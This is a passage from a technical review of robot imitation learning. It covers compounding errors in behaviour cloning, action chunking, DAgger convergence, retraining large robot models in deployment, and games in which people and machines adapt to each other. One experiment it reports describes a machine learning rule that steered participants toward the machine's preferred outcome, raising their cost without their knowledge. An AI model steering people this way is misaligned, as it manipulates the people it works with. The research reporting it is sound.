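Here C is at least 1, the sum runs over k from 1 to t, and ρ is below 1, so the effect of every disturbance fades exponentially. The condition must hold both in *open loop*, when the actions do not respond to the state, and in *closed loop*, when the expert is in control. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic.

The learner is given n demonstrations of H steps each, but not the dynamics, and it cannot practise or request more data. It must return a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds no randomness except noise that is the same in every state.

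Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to a small value ε_n, which falls as n grows. When it acts for itself, however, any learner restricted to simple policies has an error on at least one of these problems of at least a constant times

min(1.05ᴴ ε_n, 1/(ML²))

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 11 for 50 steps and 130 for 100. The result covers every way of using the demonstrations, including inferring the expert's reward first.

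The proof rests on two systems of the form x' = Ax + u. With one choice of the construction's parameter, their matrices are

A₁ = [1.2, 0.3; −0.3, 0.6] and A₂ = [−0.95, 0.3; 0, 0.6]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Both are stable without any control, with eigenvalues of 0.9 (twice) for the first and of −0.95 and 0.6 for the second. Some demonstrations start on the second axis, where the two experts behave identically. Each cancels the 0.3 through which the second component affects the first, so these demonstrations cannot reveal which system the learner faces.

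A copy that matches the experts also cancels the 0.3 link that kept the first system stable. A deviation along the first axis now changes by a factor of 1.2 + a in the first system and −0.95 + a in the second, where a is the copy's reaction. Stability requires a below −0.2 in the first system and above −0.05 in the second, so no single value stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step in both. The remaining demonstrations start elsewhere and require a nonlinear skill that the copy can only approximate. Its small error there creates the first deviation along this axis.

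When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the full construction, behaviour cloning's error when controlling the system rose during training, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system is stable when actions don't depend on its state.

A policy can escape the result by dropping any one of the conditions that make it simple. Suppose the next state is x' = ±1.2x + u, where the sign is fixed but unknown. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of them must cancel the ±1.2x term. Choosing between them at random, or switching abruptly as x changes size, can also limit the growth. A learner that knows the dynamics can reject any policy that would destabilise them. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations also prevent exponential growth, even with ordinary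 behaviour cloning.

If the system may be unstable in open loop, every learner has some problem on which its errors grow like 2ᴴ, even if its policy remembers the past. However, the proof needs at least 37 state variables for a task of 50 steps. Both results concern the worst problem in a family, so they show that low training error cannot guarantee good behaviour, but they do not predict how often real robots fail.

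Another response is to divide continuous actions into discrete levels, since errors compound less severely when a copy can match the expert's choice exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues had warned that rounding errors can also compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) uses discrete levels and controls the rounding error.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

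Many robots now use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before looking at the state again. The robot uses feedback less often this way, but a badly copied reaction can be worse than no reaction. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable in open loop.

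Suppose each new plan can triple a deviation, which then shrinks to 0.9 times its size at each step while the robot carries out the chunk. After ten steps the deviation is 3 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 times its original size, but after eleven it is only 0.94 times. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which replanning enlarges the deviation. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action does not guarantee that deviations shrink. The proof also assumes that the learned policy would stabilise some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate.

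Robot arms often get their open-loop stability from a low-level controller that pulls the arm towards a commanded position. In a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success. Chunking was disastrous for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability.

The settings of the low-level controller also matter. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses a controller whose stiffness K_p pulls the arm towards its target and whose damping K_d resists motion. For a single joint with independent, zero-mean action errors of intensity σ², the variance of the position error settles at

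σ²K_p / (2K_d)

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance. A stiff controller can therefore do worse than a soft one even if its policy has a lower validation loss. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on that loss multiplied by the controller's amplification, with an allowance for unfamiliar data. Persistent bias or contact makes the errors depend on one another, so the calculation needs a larger error estimate.

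For systems that are unstable in open loop, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but record the actions the expert intended. In the one-variable example, noise might push x to 0.5, where the human's action is −0.15 and the copy's is −0.025. The squared difference between them is 2,500 times as large as at x = 0.01, so training can correct the copy's slope.

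Noise added to the demonstrator's actions enters the system in the same way as the policy's errors, so it pushes the system in the directions in which those errors would grow most. It doesn't have to excite every direction, as persistent excitation would require. A theorem that assumes smooth dynamics shows that, with an equal mix of noisy and clean demonstrations, the trajectory error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. In the HalfCheetah simulation, noise injection performed about as well as methods that repeatedly collect new labels. Recording the noisy actions as labels ruined the policy. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

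### Does chunking work because it is stable?

Later experiments support other explanations for chunking's success. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Old observations can help because the robot had accumulated less error when it made them. They also help a robot copy people who pause, since the current state alone doesn't show how long a pause has lasted.

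| Success rate (%) | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90, 90 simulated tasks | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic, square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic, tool hanging | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay was enough on Libero-90 but not on tool hanging. Running the chunk-trained policy with randomly varying delays recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that such a policy acts like an ensemble, because it has learned to predict each action from observations of many ages.

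*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) places more emphasis on the demonstrator's memory. For policies trained on simulated experts that used only the current state, replanning at every step generally worked best. Policies that saw a long enough history also gained nothing from executing chunks. In Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, however, chunks helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the cause was too little training data or the expert's success rate of about 70%, because keeping only the successful runs can make the actions appear to depend on more than the current state.

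In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested that assumption on 12 simulated manipulation tasks by disturbing one action, replaying the following actions unchanged, and measuring whether the deviation grew. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank, at a rate that would at least halve it, in at most 5.5% of states in any task. It clearly grew, at a rate that would at least double it, in 3% to 31% of states, and in most of the others it changed too little to count as either. Over the first eight steps, it clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states, because deviations tended to grow quickly and then level off.

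The constant C in Zhang and colleagues' assumption allows a deviation to grow at first, but it must then fade, and few states showed this within 24 steps. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink. Goyal didn't measure which chunk length gives the best task performance, so chunking may still help on these tasks, though the theorem would not explain why.

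### Large deviations, contact, delays and unsafe demonstrations

An eigenvalue inside the unit circle shows only that small deviations die out. In the one-variable example, if the motor cannot produce an action larger than 0.2, the human's gain of 0.3 still gives a factor of 0.8 near zero, but a deviation of 2.1 becomes 1.1 × 2.1 − 0.2 = 2.11 and keeps growing. The boundary is at 2, which cannot be calculated from the eigenvalue at zero.

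Contact can make the error equation fail even for tiny deviations, because the equation's derivatives cannot describe a sudden jump in force. A peg that is slightly off-centre slides into its hole, but one slightly further off hits the rim, and the force on it changes abruptly. Goyal measured human demonstrations of four Robomimic tasks and found that deviations grew fastest in tool hanging, which requires a precise insertion, though the comparison doesn't isolate contact as the cause. Stable-BC could play air hockey despite the collisions because its model-free version analyses only the paddle's motion and treats the puck as part of the surroundings.

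Delay can destabilise the motion loop as well as the learning loop. If the human's correction of 0.3x arrives five steps late, the deviation oscillates and grows. The delayed policies of Lazzati and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they are trained with the delay, but an unexpected lag in a camera or motor changes the error equation after training.

Even a perfectly stable policy only returns the robot to the motion people demonstrated. If people carry the cup 3 cm from the pitcher in every demonstration, and the failure set covers distances under 5 cm, a stable policy will reliably enter the failure set. Even if the demonstrations are safe, a robot that has drifted to the other side of the pitcher may hit it on the way back.

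## Retraining on data that the robot's own behaviour produced

A robot that learns only from demonstrations has little data about its own mistakes. One remedy is to run the robot, have a person correct what goes wrong, and retrain it on the corrections. Learning and motion then form a loop, because each new policy changes where the robot goes, which changes the data for the next policy. The loop can fail to settle even if every round of training fits its data as well as possible.

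### The DAgger loop

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), the method that ConformalDAgger extends. The robot first learns a policy from an expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, and the expert labels each state the robot visited with the action they would have taken. The robot adds these labels to its earlier data, trains a new policy on all the data, and runs that policy in the next round. At the end, it keeps the policy that scored best in validation.

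A car that learned from people driving in the middle of a lane can drift towards the edge. A round of DAgger adds an expert's examples of how to steer back to its training data. The new policy drifts less or differently, so it visits other states, which the expert then labels. The data therefore depend on the policy, whereas most statistical learning theory assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source.

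Ross and colleagues derive limits on how much a policy's mistakes can add to the expert's total penalty over a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's states can add up to T²ε. If it errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, it adds at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, the limit falls from 100, the highest total penalty possible, to 5.

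DAgger's guarantee covers only the best policy in the sequence. Finding that policy takes extra data, so practitioners often keep the last one, as Cheng and Boots (2018) point out in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*. They show that the last policy can be much worse than the first.

### Static and dynamic regret

Let θ now stand for the policy's weights, and let L(ψ, θ) be the average disagreement between policy θ and the expert in the states that policy ψ reaches. In round n the robot runs θ_n, so its loss is L(θ_n, θ_n). *Static regret* compares the total loss with that of the best single policy on the same data:

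Σ L(θ_n, θ_n) − min_θ Σ L(θ_n, θ)

If the loss is strongly convex, DAgger's average static regret falls roughly as 1/N over N rounds. But low average regret doesn't guarantee a good final policy, because one bad policy hardly changes an average over a thousand rounds. Static regret is also measured against the best single policy for all the rounds, which may itself be poor because it has to fit states that only the poor early policies reached.

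In Cheng and Boots's example, a policy repeats one action, x, for two steps. The first step takes the system from 0 to 10x. The expert recommends an action equal to the current state, and only the second step counts, so the loss is (10x − x)². The policy x = 0 has zero loss. But if DAgger starts from x = 1, its next three policies are x = 10, 55 and 220, because each new value is ten times the average of the earlier ones.

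Now suppose x must stay between −1 and 1 and starts at 0.1. Every later policy is x = 1. The loss rises from 0.81 to 81 and stays there. Yet the total static regret is only 0.81 however long training continues, because x = 1 is also the best single policy for the data that these policies produced.

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, which extends their 2018 workshop paper, judge DAgger by its *dynamic regret* instead:

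Σ [ L(θ_n, θ_n) − min_θ L(θ_n, θ) ]

Dynamic regret compares each policy with the best one for the states that policy reached in that round. Lee and colleagues give the example of a car that follows lanes well but avoids collisions badly. Its static regret can be low if it does well on average over past situations, but low dynamic regret means it does nearly as well as any available policy could in the situations it now meets.

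Dynamic regret is the stricter measure, but it doesn't show whether a policy is good. In the example with limited x, it also totals 0.81. Once the robot has reached the state 10, no allowed action is better than 1, and the measure doesn't account for the possibility that a different policy would never have reached that state.

### When the sequence of policies settles

Cheng and Boots's condition compares two constants, α and β. The constant α is the minimum curvature of the loss, so the slope of the loss changes by at least α when θ moves by one unit and the data stay fixed. The constant β measures how sensitive the loss is to the policy that generated the data, so the slope changes by at most β when ψ moves by one unit and θ stays fixed. DAgger's policies converge if β/α is below 1.

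When the policy moves some distance, the best policy for the data it now produces moves at most β/α times as far. If β/α is below 1, exactly one policy is the best for its own data, and the sequence of retrained policies approaches it.

Convergence can still be slow. After N rounds, Cheng and Boots's bound on the gap between the last policy and the best one for its data is proportional to

N^(2(β/α − 1))

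Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds when the ratio is 0.5, and 100,000 times as many when it is 0.9. The theorem assumes exact losses, and when each round gives only a sample of states, the robot may have to collect more data in later rounds to keep improving.

For an example with made-up numbers, let θ be the speed at which a robot approaches a table. After a fast approach it tends to overshoot, and the expert's labels recommend slower motion. After a slow one, the labels recommend faster motion. Suppose the best speed for the data from speed ψ is c − rψ, so that L(ψ, θ) = (θ − c + rψ)². Then α is 2, β is 2r, and the ratio is r. A robot that retrains on the latest round alone follows

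θ' = c − rθ

With r = 0.5 and c = 1.5, a starting speed of 0 leads to speeds of 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.94 over the next four rounds of training, and the sequence converges to 1. With r = 1.2 and c = 2.2, the right speed is still 1, but a starting speed of 0.9 leads to 1.12, 0.86, 1.17 and 0.79. Each error is 1.2 times as large as the last and has the opposite sign, even though every round finds the best speed for its data.

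DAgger itself would converge in this case, because it trains on the data from all rounds together. Starting from 0.9, the speed goes to 1.12, 0.988 and then 0.997, because speeds that are too high and too low cancel in the pooled data. Moving only halfway to the new optimum in each round also works, and cuts the error to a tenth each time. Neither remedy works in Cheng and Boots's example, where a larger x leads to labels for which the best x is larger still, so the errors don't cancel.

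A ratio above 1 therefore does not prove that training will diverge. In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) show that the direction of the data's reaction matters as well as its strength. They also prove that driving average dynamic regret to zero is equivalent to finding a policy that is best for its own data, which in general is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. For ratios above 1, they know of no efficient method that works on every problem.

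### Making the loop more stable

Ross and colleagues suggested letting the expert choose some of the actions while the robot collects data. Cheng and Boots show that this lowers the ratio, since the states then depend less on the robot's policy. But for a task of 50 steps and a ratio of 1.2, their guarantee holds only if the expert chooses more than 96% of the actions, and the accompanying bound on performance becomes too loose to be useful.

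It is easier to mix in the expert's original demonstrations. They don't change with the robot's policy, so they add curvature to the training loss without making it more sensitive to the policy. If the ratio is 1.2, adding them with a weight slightly above 0.2 brings it below 1, provided their loss is as strongly curved as the rest.

The designer can also add a penalty on large weights. A penalty of 0.5θ² on the approach speed lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, so retraining on the latest round converges. Like leakage, the penalty also shifts the result, in this case from a speed of 1 to 0.81. If the penalty is too strong, the robot behaves very steadily but performs its task badly.

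Lee and colleagues tried to find the right strength during training. Their method, adaptive on-policy regularisation, divides the distance that the optimum moved by the distance that the policy moved, and averages this estimate over rounds. It then sets the new penalty strength to

(1 − t) × old strength + t × estimated ratio × old strength

where t is a small step size. The penalty increases when the estimated ratio is above 1 and decreases when it is below. The estimate can be too low, because it reflects only the policies that the robot has tried.

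They tested the method in simulation with linear policies and an algorithm as the expert. One task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. With weak pushes, DAgger performed about as well as the expert. With pushes five times as strong, DAgger's performance jumped between good and bad from round to round. Adaptive regularisation reduced the jumps for most of ten starting angles. It made no difference to a learner that took one gradient step per round, whose performance was already fairly steady.

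For a simulated two-legged walker with five times the usual force, the method turned erratic learning into steady performance after about 200 rounds. A one-legged hopper also became steadier, but it travelled a shorter distance on average. Lee and colleagues looked for settings where DAgger would fail, so these results don't show how often it fails in practice.

The simulations are now mainly of historical interest. The theorems still hold for any robot that meets their assumptions, which exclude systems with sudden jumps. Even the cart may not meet these assumptions, because a tiny change in the policy's weights can turn a push to the left into a push to the right.

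### A teacher who improves during training

DAgger assumes that the expert would always give the same label in the same state. But someone who is new to a remote-control interface may give poor labels at first and better ones later, and DAgger keeps them all. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, asked how well such a robot does when the final teacher's labels are the standard. Their bound is

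regret against the final teacher ≤ regret against the teachers along the way + 4δ Σ D_n

Here δ is the largest possible distance between two actions, and D_n is the average distance between round n's labels and the labels the final teacher would give in the same states. The bound holds for both static and dynamic regret.

Suppose δ = 1 and D_n is 0.2/n. After 100 rounds the extra regret is at most about 4.1 in total, or 0.04 per round, and the average keeps falling. If the labels instead stay 0.2 away from the final ones until the end, the extra term stays at 0.8 per round. The proof requires only that the teacher settles, so it also covers a teacher who settles into a bad habit.

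For dynamic regret, the robot's data must also not change too much when its policy changes. If the robot learns by gradient descent, Cheng and colleagues require β/α to be below α/(2γ), where γ is the greatest curvature of the loss. Balakrishna and colleagues rely on this result but state the inequality backwards, and the proof supports only the original direction.

The teacher in the experiments was an algorithm, PETS, rather than a person. PETS learns a model of the robot's motion and plans with it, so it improves as data arrive. A fast policy learned to match PETS on simulated reaching and pushing tasks and on a real surgical robot. In simulation, the policy ran up to 80 times as fast as the planner. On the surgical robot, it chose actions about 20 times as fast, but the hardware limited the overall speedup to about 1.5 times.

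### Large robot models that learn in deployment

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers now retrain such models on the robot's own attempts, including moments when a person took over. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale.

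*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. A robot attempts a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may step in to correct mistakes. A network separate from the policy learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The training program uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected, except that it always labels human corrections as better. The policy then trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input. When the robot is in use, this input is set to "better" so that the policy produces actions of that kind.

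The method more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on task demonstrations alone. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

Amin and colleagues also measured two successive rounds on two tasks. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts per round without human corrections, and completions per hour rose by 50% overall. For assembling boxes, they collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions in each round. After the first round, the success rate improved but completions per hour fell. After the second, the success rate improved again and completions per hour rose to about twice the original level.

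They restart each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest one, which they found helped avoid drift. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same with humanoid robots in shops. Restarting prevents errors in the weights from carrying over directly, but the latest policy still determines where the new data come from, so the feedback loop remains. *BEE* (2026) keeps the VLA fixed and trains a smaller policy to adjust its actions.

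Amin and colleagues collect a batch of data before each retraining, whereas *SOP* (2026), a system from the robot maker AgiBot, retrains continuously. Several robots send data from their attempts and from human interventions to a central computer, which updates one shared VLA. The robots usually receive new weights within seconds or tens of seconds and switch to them between attempts. Success rates were often at least twice those of the same training methods used without SOP. Robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse.

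For each task, SOP draws 20% to 80% of its training examples from new robot data and the rest from stored human demonstrations. The stated purpose of this mix is to adapt quickly without neglecting any task, but the stored data should also stabilise the feedback loop in the way Cheng and Boots describe. If the losses on both kinds of data were equally curved, using 80% new data would multiply the ratio β/α by 0.8, so training would still converge with an original ratio of up to 1.25. This is only a rough guide, because a VLA does not meet the theorem's assumptions.

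*Pixel-UMI* (2026) also reports two rounds of retraining, on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. Average task progress rose from 7% to 51% after the first round and 80% after the second. When the robot trained only on the segments in which a person had intervened, progress reached 47% and then 70%, so the rest of each corrected attempt was useful too.

Two rounds of retraining can show that retraining helps, but not whether the policy is converging or will later oscillate. The 36-hour run doesn't show this either, because a robot can perform steadily for hours with one policy and badly after the next update. None of the results above includes a direct test, which would retrain the policy over many rounds and record its success rate in each round and how much its actions change on a fixed set of situations.

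### Assumptions that large neural policies break

The ratio β/α is meaningful only if the loss is strongly curved in the policy's weights. Many different weights can give a large network the same behaviour, so its loss is flat in some directions, which makes α zero and means the condition can't hold. The squared error is still strongly curved in the actions, which suggests measuring stability by behaviour, but Cheng and Boots's theorem doesn't cover that case. Training also stops well before an exact minimum, so the next policy depends on the starting weights and the length of training as well as the data.

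Human interventions differ from DAgger's labels. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the expert typically shows how to recover after something has gone wrong, instead of labelling every state the robot visited. The mistake before the recovery should not be copied. Amin and colleagues add that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtler aspects of performance such as speed. In *ALOE* (2026), which retrains a VLA in a similar way, people intervened often in early rounds and less as the policy improved. The policy therefore affects both how often people correct the robot and the states in which they do so.

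The theory also assumes that running the same policy twice gives the same loss function. In every round, Amin and colleagues' method retrains the network that evaluates the actions, so an action rated better than expected in one round may be rated worse than expected in the next. Contact breaks the continuity assumption too, because a tiny change in the policy can then produce very different data.

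## When the person is learning at the same time

People adapt to the robots they teach. Someone may get used to how a robot arm carries a cup and stop minding a path they first disliked. The robot's behaviour has then changed the true value θ*, whereas ordinary drift in what a person wants doesn't depend on the robot.

Suppose that at each step the robot closes a fraction c of the gap between its estimate and what the person currently wants, while the person gives up a fraction r of the same gap:

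θ' = θ + c(θ* − θ)

θ*' = θ* − r(θ* − θ)

Each step multiplies the gap between the estimate and the true value by 1 − c − r. With c = r = 0.25, an estimate of 0.2 and a true value of 1 converge to 0.6. The tracking error goes to zero, but half of that reduction comes from the person giving up part of what they wanted. With c = r = 1, each side adopts the other's old value, so the two values swap at every step and never converge. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a paper on using deep learning to design economic policies, compares such failures to two pedestrians who collide because both step the same way to avoid each other. One remedy it describes is to let one side adapt quickly and the other slowly.

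With c = r = 1.2, the gap changes sign and grows by 40% at each step. If only the person or only the robot were learning, the gap would shrink to a fifth of its size at each step, and the learning would converge. A proof of convergence therefore has to cover both of them learning at the same time.

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (2007) derives such a condition for a robot that assists people as they learn a new walking task. The pair is stable if f_R + a₀ − g_R lies between −1 and 1. Here a₀ is the share of the person's error that carries over from one step to the next, f_R is the share of its previous assistance that the robot keeps, and g_R is the strength of its response to new errors. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the person as well as on the robot's settings.

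### Nash and Stackelberg outcomes

If the two sides want different things, there may be no single θ* for them to agree on. Chasnov and colleagues study this case as a game in which the person chooses a number h, the machine chooses a number m, and each tries to lower its own cost:

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

At the *Nash equilibrium*, neither the person nor the machine can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. Minimising each cost with the other's action held fixed gives the person's best reply, h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's, m = h. Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2. If the two take turns making their best replies, their distance from this point falls to a third of its previous value in each round. If the slope of the person's reply were 2 instead of 1/3, the distance would double in each round, even though each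 would still have a single best reply.

At a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side leads, which means that it chooses its action knowing how the other will reply. If the person leads, they can count on m = h, and their cost becomes

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

This is lowest at h = 0.2. If the machine kept its action fixed there, the person could do better by lowering h, but the machine would adjust and remove the gain.

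The table gives the costs at these two points and at two others that the machine can bring about by learning in other ways.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three ways for the machine to learn

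Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with these costs, each with 20 new participants. Participants saw only a bar whose height was the square root of their own cost.

In the first experiment, where the outcome moved from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point as the machine adapted faster, the machine followed the rule

m' = (1 − α)m + αh

The machine therefore copied the person's action with a delay. At 60 updates per second, it took about four seconds to close half the distance when α was 0.003, and two updates when α was 0.3. When the machine is slow, someone who moves the mouse sees the cost of a new h on the bar while m has hardly changed, which leads them to the Nash point. When the machine is fast, the bar already reflects its response, and the person finds the Stackelberg point without knowing that they are leading.

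At the slowest setting, people's actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at the fastest setting the reverse was true. The slowest setting (α = 0) held the machine's action at −0.2, so the result there shows only that people find their best reply to a fixed action.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people reply to it. It played m = Lh, where L sets how strongly it follows the person, and began with L = 1. Trials came in pairs, and in the second trial of each pair the machine added a constant to its action. Dividing the resulting change in the person's action by the change in its own gave L_H, the slope of the person's reply. The machine then adopted the best L for that slope:

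L' = (1 − 2L_H) / (1 − L_H)

When L is 1, a person who always finds their best action has L_H = −0.2, so L rises to 1.17. The person responds differently to the changed machine, so the machine has to estimate L_H again. The two slopes converge to about L = 1.35 and L_H = −0.54. At that point, each side's estimate of how the other responds is correct, and each side's rule is the best one given that estimate. Game theorists call this a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*.

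After ten rounds, the slopes had shifted significantly towards this equilibrium, although the shift in the actions was not significant. The change favoured the person at the machine's expense. Modelling the person's replies correctly did not leave the machine better off, because the person kept adjusting to each new rule.

In the third experiment, the machine learned without a model of the person. It played m = Lh in one trial and used a slightly different L in the next, then moved L in the direction that gave it the lower cost. In theory this leads to L = 5/11. At h = 0, raising h then increases the person's cost directly at a rate of 2/15 and lowers it through the machine's reply at a rate of (22/75) × (5/11), which is also 2/15. The two effects cancel, so h = 0 becomes the person's best action. The machine then plays m = 0, and its cost is zero.

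People's actions moved significantly from the Stackelberg point towards the machine's optimum. The machine's final cost did not differ significantly from its minimum, although the machine's slope still differed from the predicted 5/11. By the formula, the person's cost rises by a fifth, which makes the bar about a tenth taller. This loss is small and the game had nothing at stake, but the participants were already choosing well, given how the machine responded, and it steered them without ever estimating what they wanted.

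Chasnov and colleagues repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic costs. They also repeated the third with a different starting rule and with nine choices of the machine's optimum. The outcomes again moved to the predicted points. They published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

### How a display changes the outcome

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, extended the first experiment to actions with two components. They tested 30 people on each version of the game. People again ended near the Nash point when the machine adapted slowly, about halfway between the Nash and Stackelberg points when it adapted at a medium rate, and near the Stackelberg point when it adapted quickly.

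A simulated person produced the same shift by trying small steps in two opposite directions, letting the machine respond to each, and moving in the direction that gave the better result. The simulation had 64 human and 128 machine variables, so the effect is not limited to cases with one or two variables.

Isa and colleagues also gave another 30 people a map of shaded dots around the cursor. Each dot showed the cost of that action if the machine's action did not change. The map moved people towards the Nash point, the one with the higher cost for them. It was accurate only while the machine's action stayed fixed, and people who followed it acted as though the machine would not respond. More information can therefore make a person worse off if it omits the machine's reaction.

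### Fitting how a person learns

The machine in the second experiment estimated how people reply to it, but had no model of how their understanding changes. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat the person as a learning system whose state is an internal model of the robot, θ_H. Someone who operates an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control may at first underestimate its inertia, then revise θ_H when the arm lags behind a command. The robot's actions affect what the person observes, and so what the person learns.

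No sensor can measure θ_H, so Tian and colleagues infer it from recordings of people who are still learning. They assume that people act almost optimally given their current beliefs, and search for the starting θ_H and the learning rule that make the recorded actions most probable. They do not fix the form of the rule in advance, so a neural network can represent it.

In general, the search would have to solve a new planning problem for every θ_H it considers. Tian and colleagues avoid this by approximating the arm's motion as linear and the person's costs as quadratic, which gives a formula for the best action.

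For example, suppose each unit of command moves the arm by b, and the person cares equally about squared distance from the target and squared command. At each step, a person who believes that b is 1 gives a command of 0.62 times the remaining distance, and one who believes that b is 0.5 gives 0.78 times. If b is really 0.5 and someone's multiplier rises from 0.62 to 0.78 over a session, the fitted rule can describe how quickly they learned about the arm.

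The same rise would occur if the person still believed that b is 1 but came to care 2.8 times as much about distance. The designer cannot distinguish the two explanations here using commands alone, and so has to decide whether θ_H represents the arm's physics or the person's preferences. If the designer chooses wrongly, the robot may try to correct a belief that the person does not hold.

Once the robot has a rule for how the person learns, it plans over a joint state made up of the physical state and θ_H. It can then choose a motion partly for what the person will learn from it. Tian and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were learning a robot's physics, their own preferences or a goal, and in a study where participants operated a real seven-joint arm. They report that the method can help people become better operators, but they still regard influencing human learning as an open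 problem.

Their model of the person assumes that people plan as if the robot exerted no effort, so it leaves out one kind of adaptation, in which the person notices the robot's influence and starts to work with it or against it.

### When person and robot move the same load

If a person and a robot push on the same object, the best force for each depends on the force from the other. In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) combined a *differential game*, in which the players act continuously over time, with an observer that estimates the person's control law. They showed in simulations and experiments with people that this combination can produce a stable interaction, identify the control laws precisely, and complete the task with minimum effort.

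A one-variable game shows how the sharing works. Let ξ be the distance from the target, and let it change at a rate equal to the sum of the two forces. Each side minimises the total over time of q times ξ² plus its own squared force. At the Nash equilibrium, each applies a force of −P times ξ, where the gains P satisfy

q_H = P_H² + 2P_H P_R

q_R = P_R² + 2P_H P_R

If both values of q are 3, both gains are 1. If the person relaxes completely, the person's gain, P_H, falls to zero and the robot's gain rises to 1.73. In this simple case, the robot's gain stays positive even if the robot misjudges the person. A wrong estimate therefore changes how the two share the work but does not make the motion unstable, as long as the person does not push away from the target. Reaction delays would require a separate analysis.

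The robot can estimate P_H only from the person's response to errors, and when ξ is zero there is no response to observe, which is another case of too little excitation. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, point out this paradox in earlier game controllers, which could not identify a person's cost function when the pair performed the task well. Their controller plans over a short time horizon and repeatedly fits the person's cost function to recent motion and force.

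They tested it on a wrist exoskeleton that carried a one-kilogram load while the wearer tracked a moving target. When ten participants followed instructions to work actively, the estimated weight they placed on position error levelled off within about 15 seconds, and it dropped rapidly when they became passive.

Another 20 participants were not told how much to contribute. The controller's estimates for them settled in about 20 seconds, and 74% of the variation was between people, so the controller was detecting lasting individual differences. Participants used less force and tracked the target more accurately than they did without assistance. The evidence for stability is empirical, because Hafs and colleagues cannot guarantee that their fitting procedure finds the best estimate.

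The same 20 people then tried four values of a setting λ. Raising λ puts less weight on limiting the robot's effort and more on limiting the person's. As λ increased, people supplied less force and the robot supplied more, while position error showed no clear change. At the maximum setting, people became more passive and their individual differences largely disappeared. Accurate tracking therefore does not show that a patient in rehabilitation is still doing the exercise.

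### Assistance as a system that the person controls

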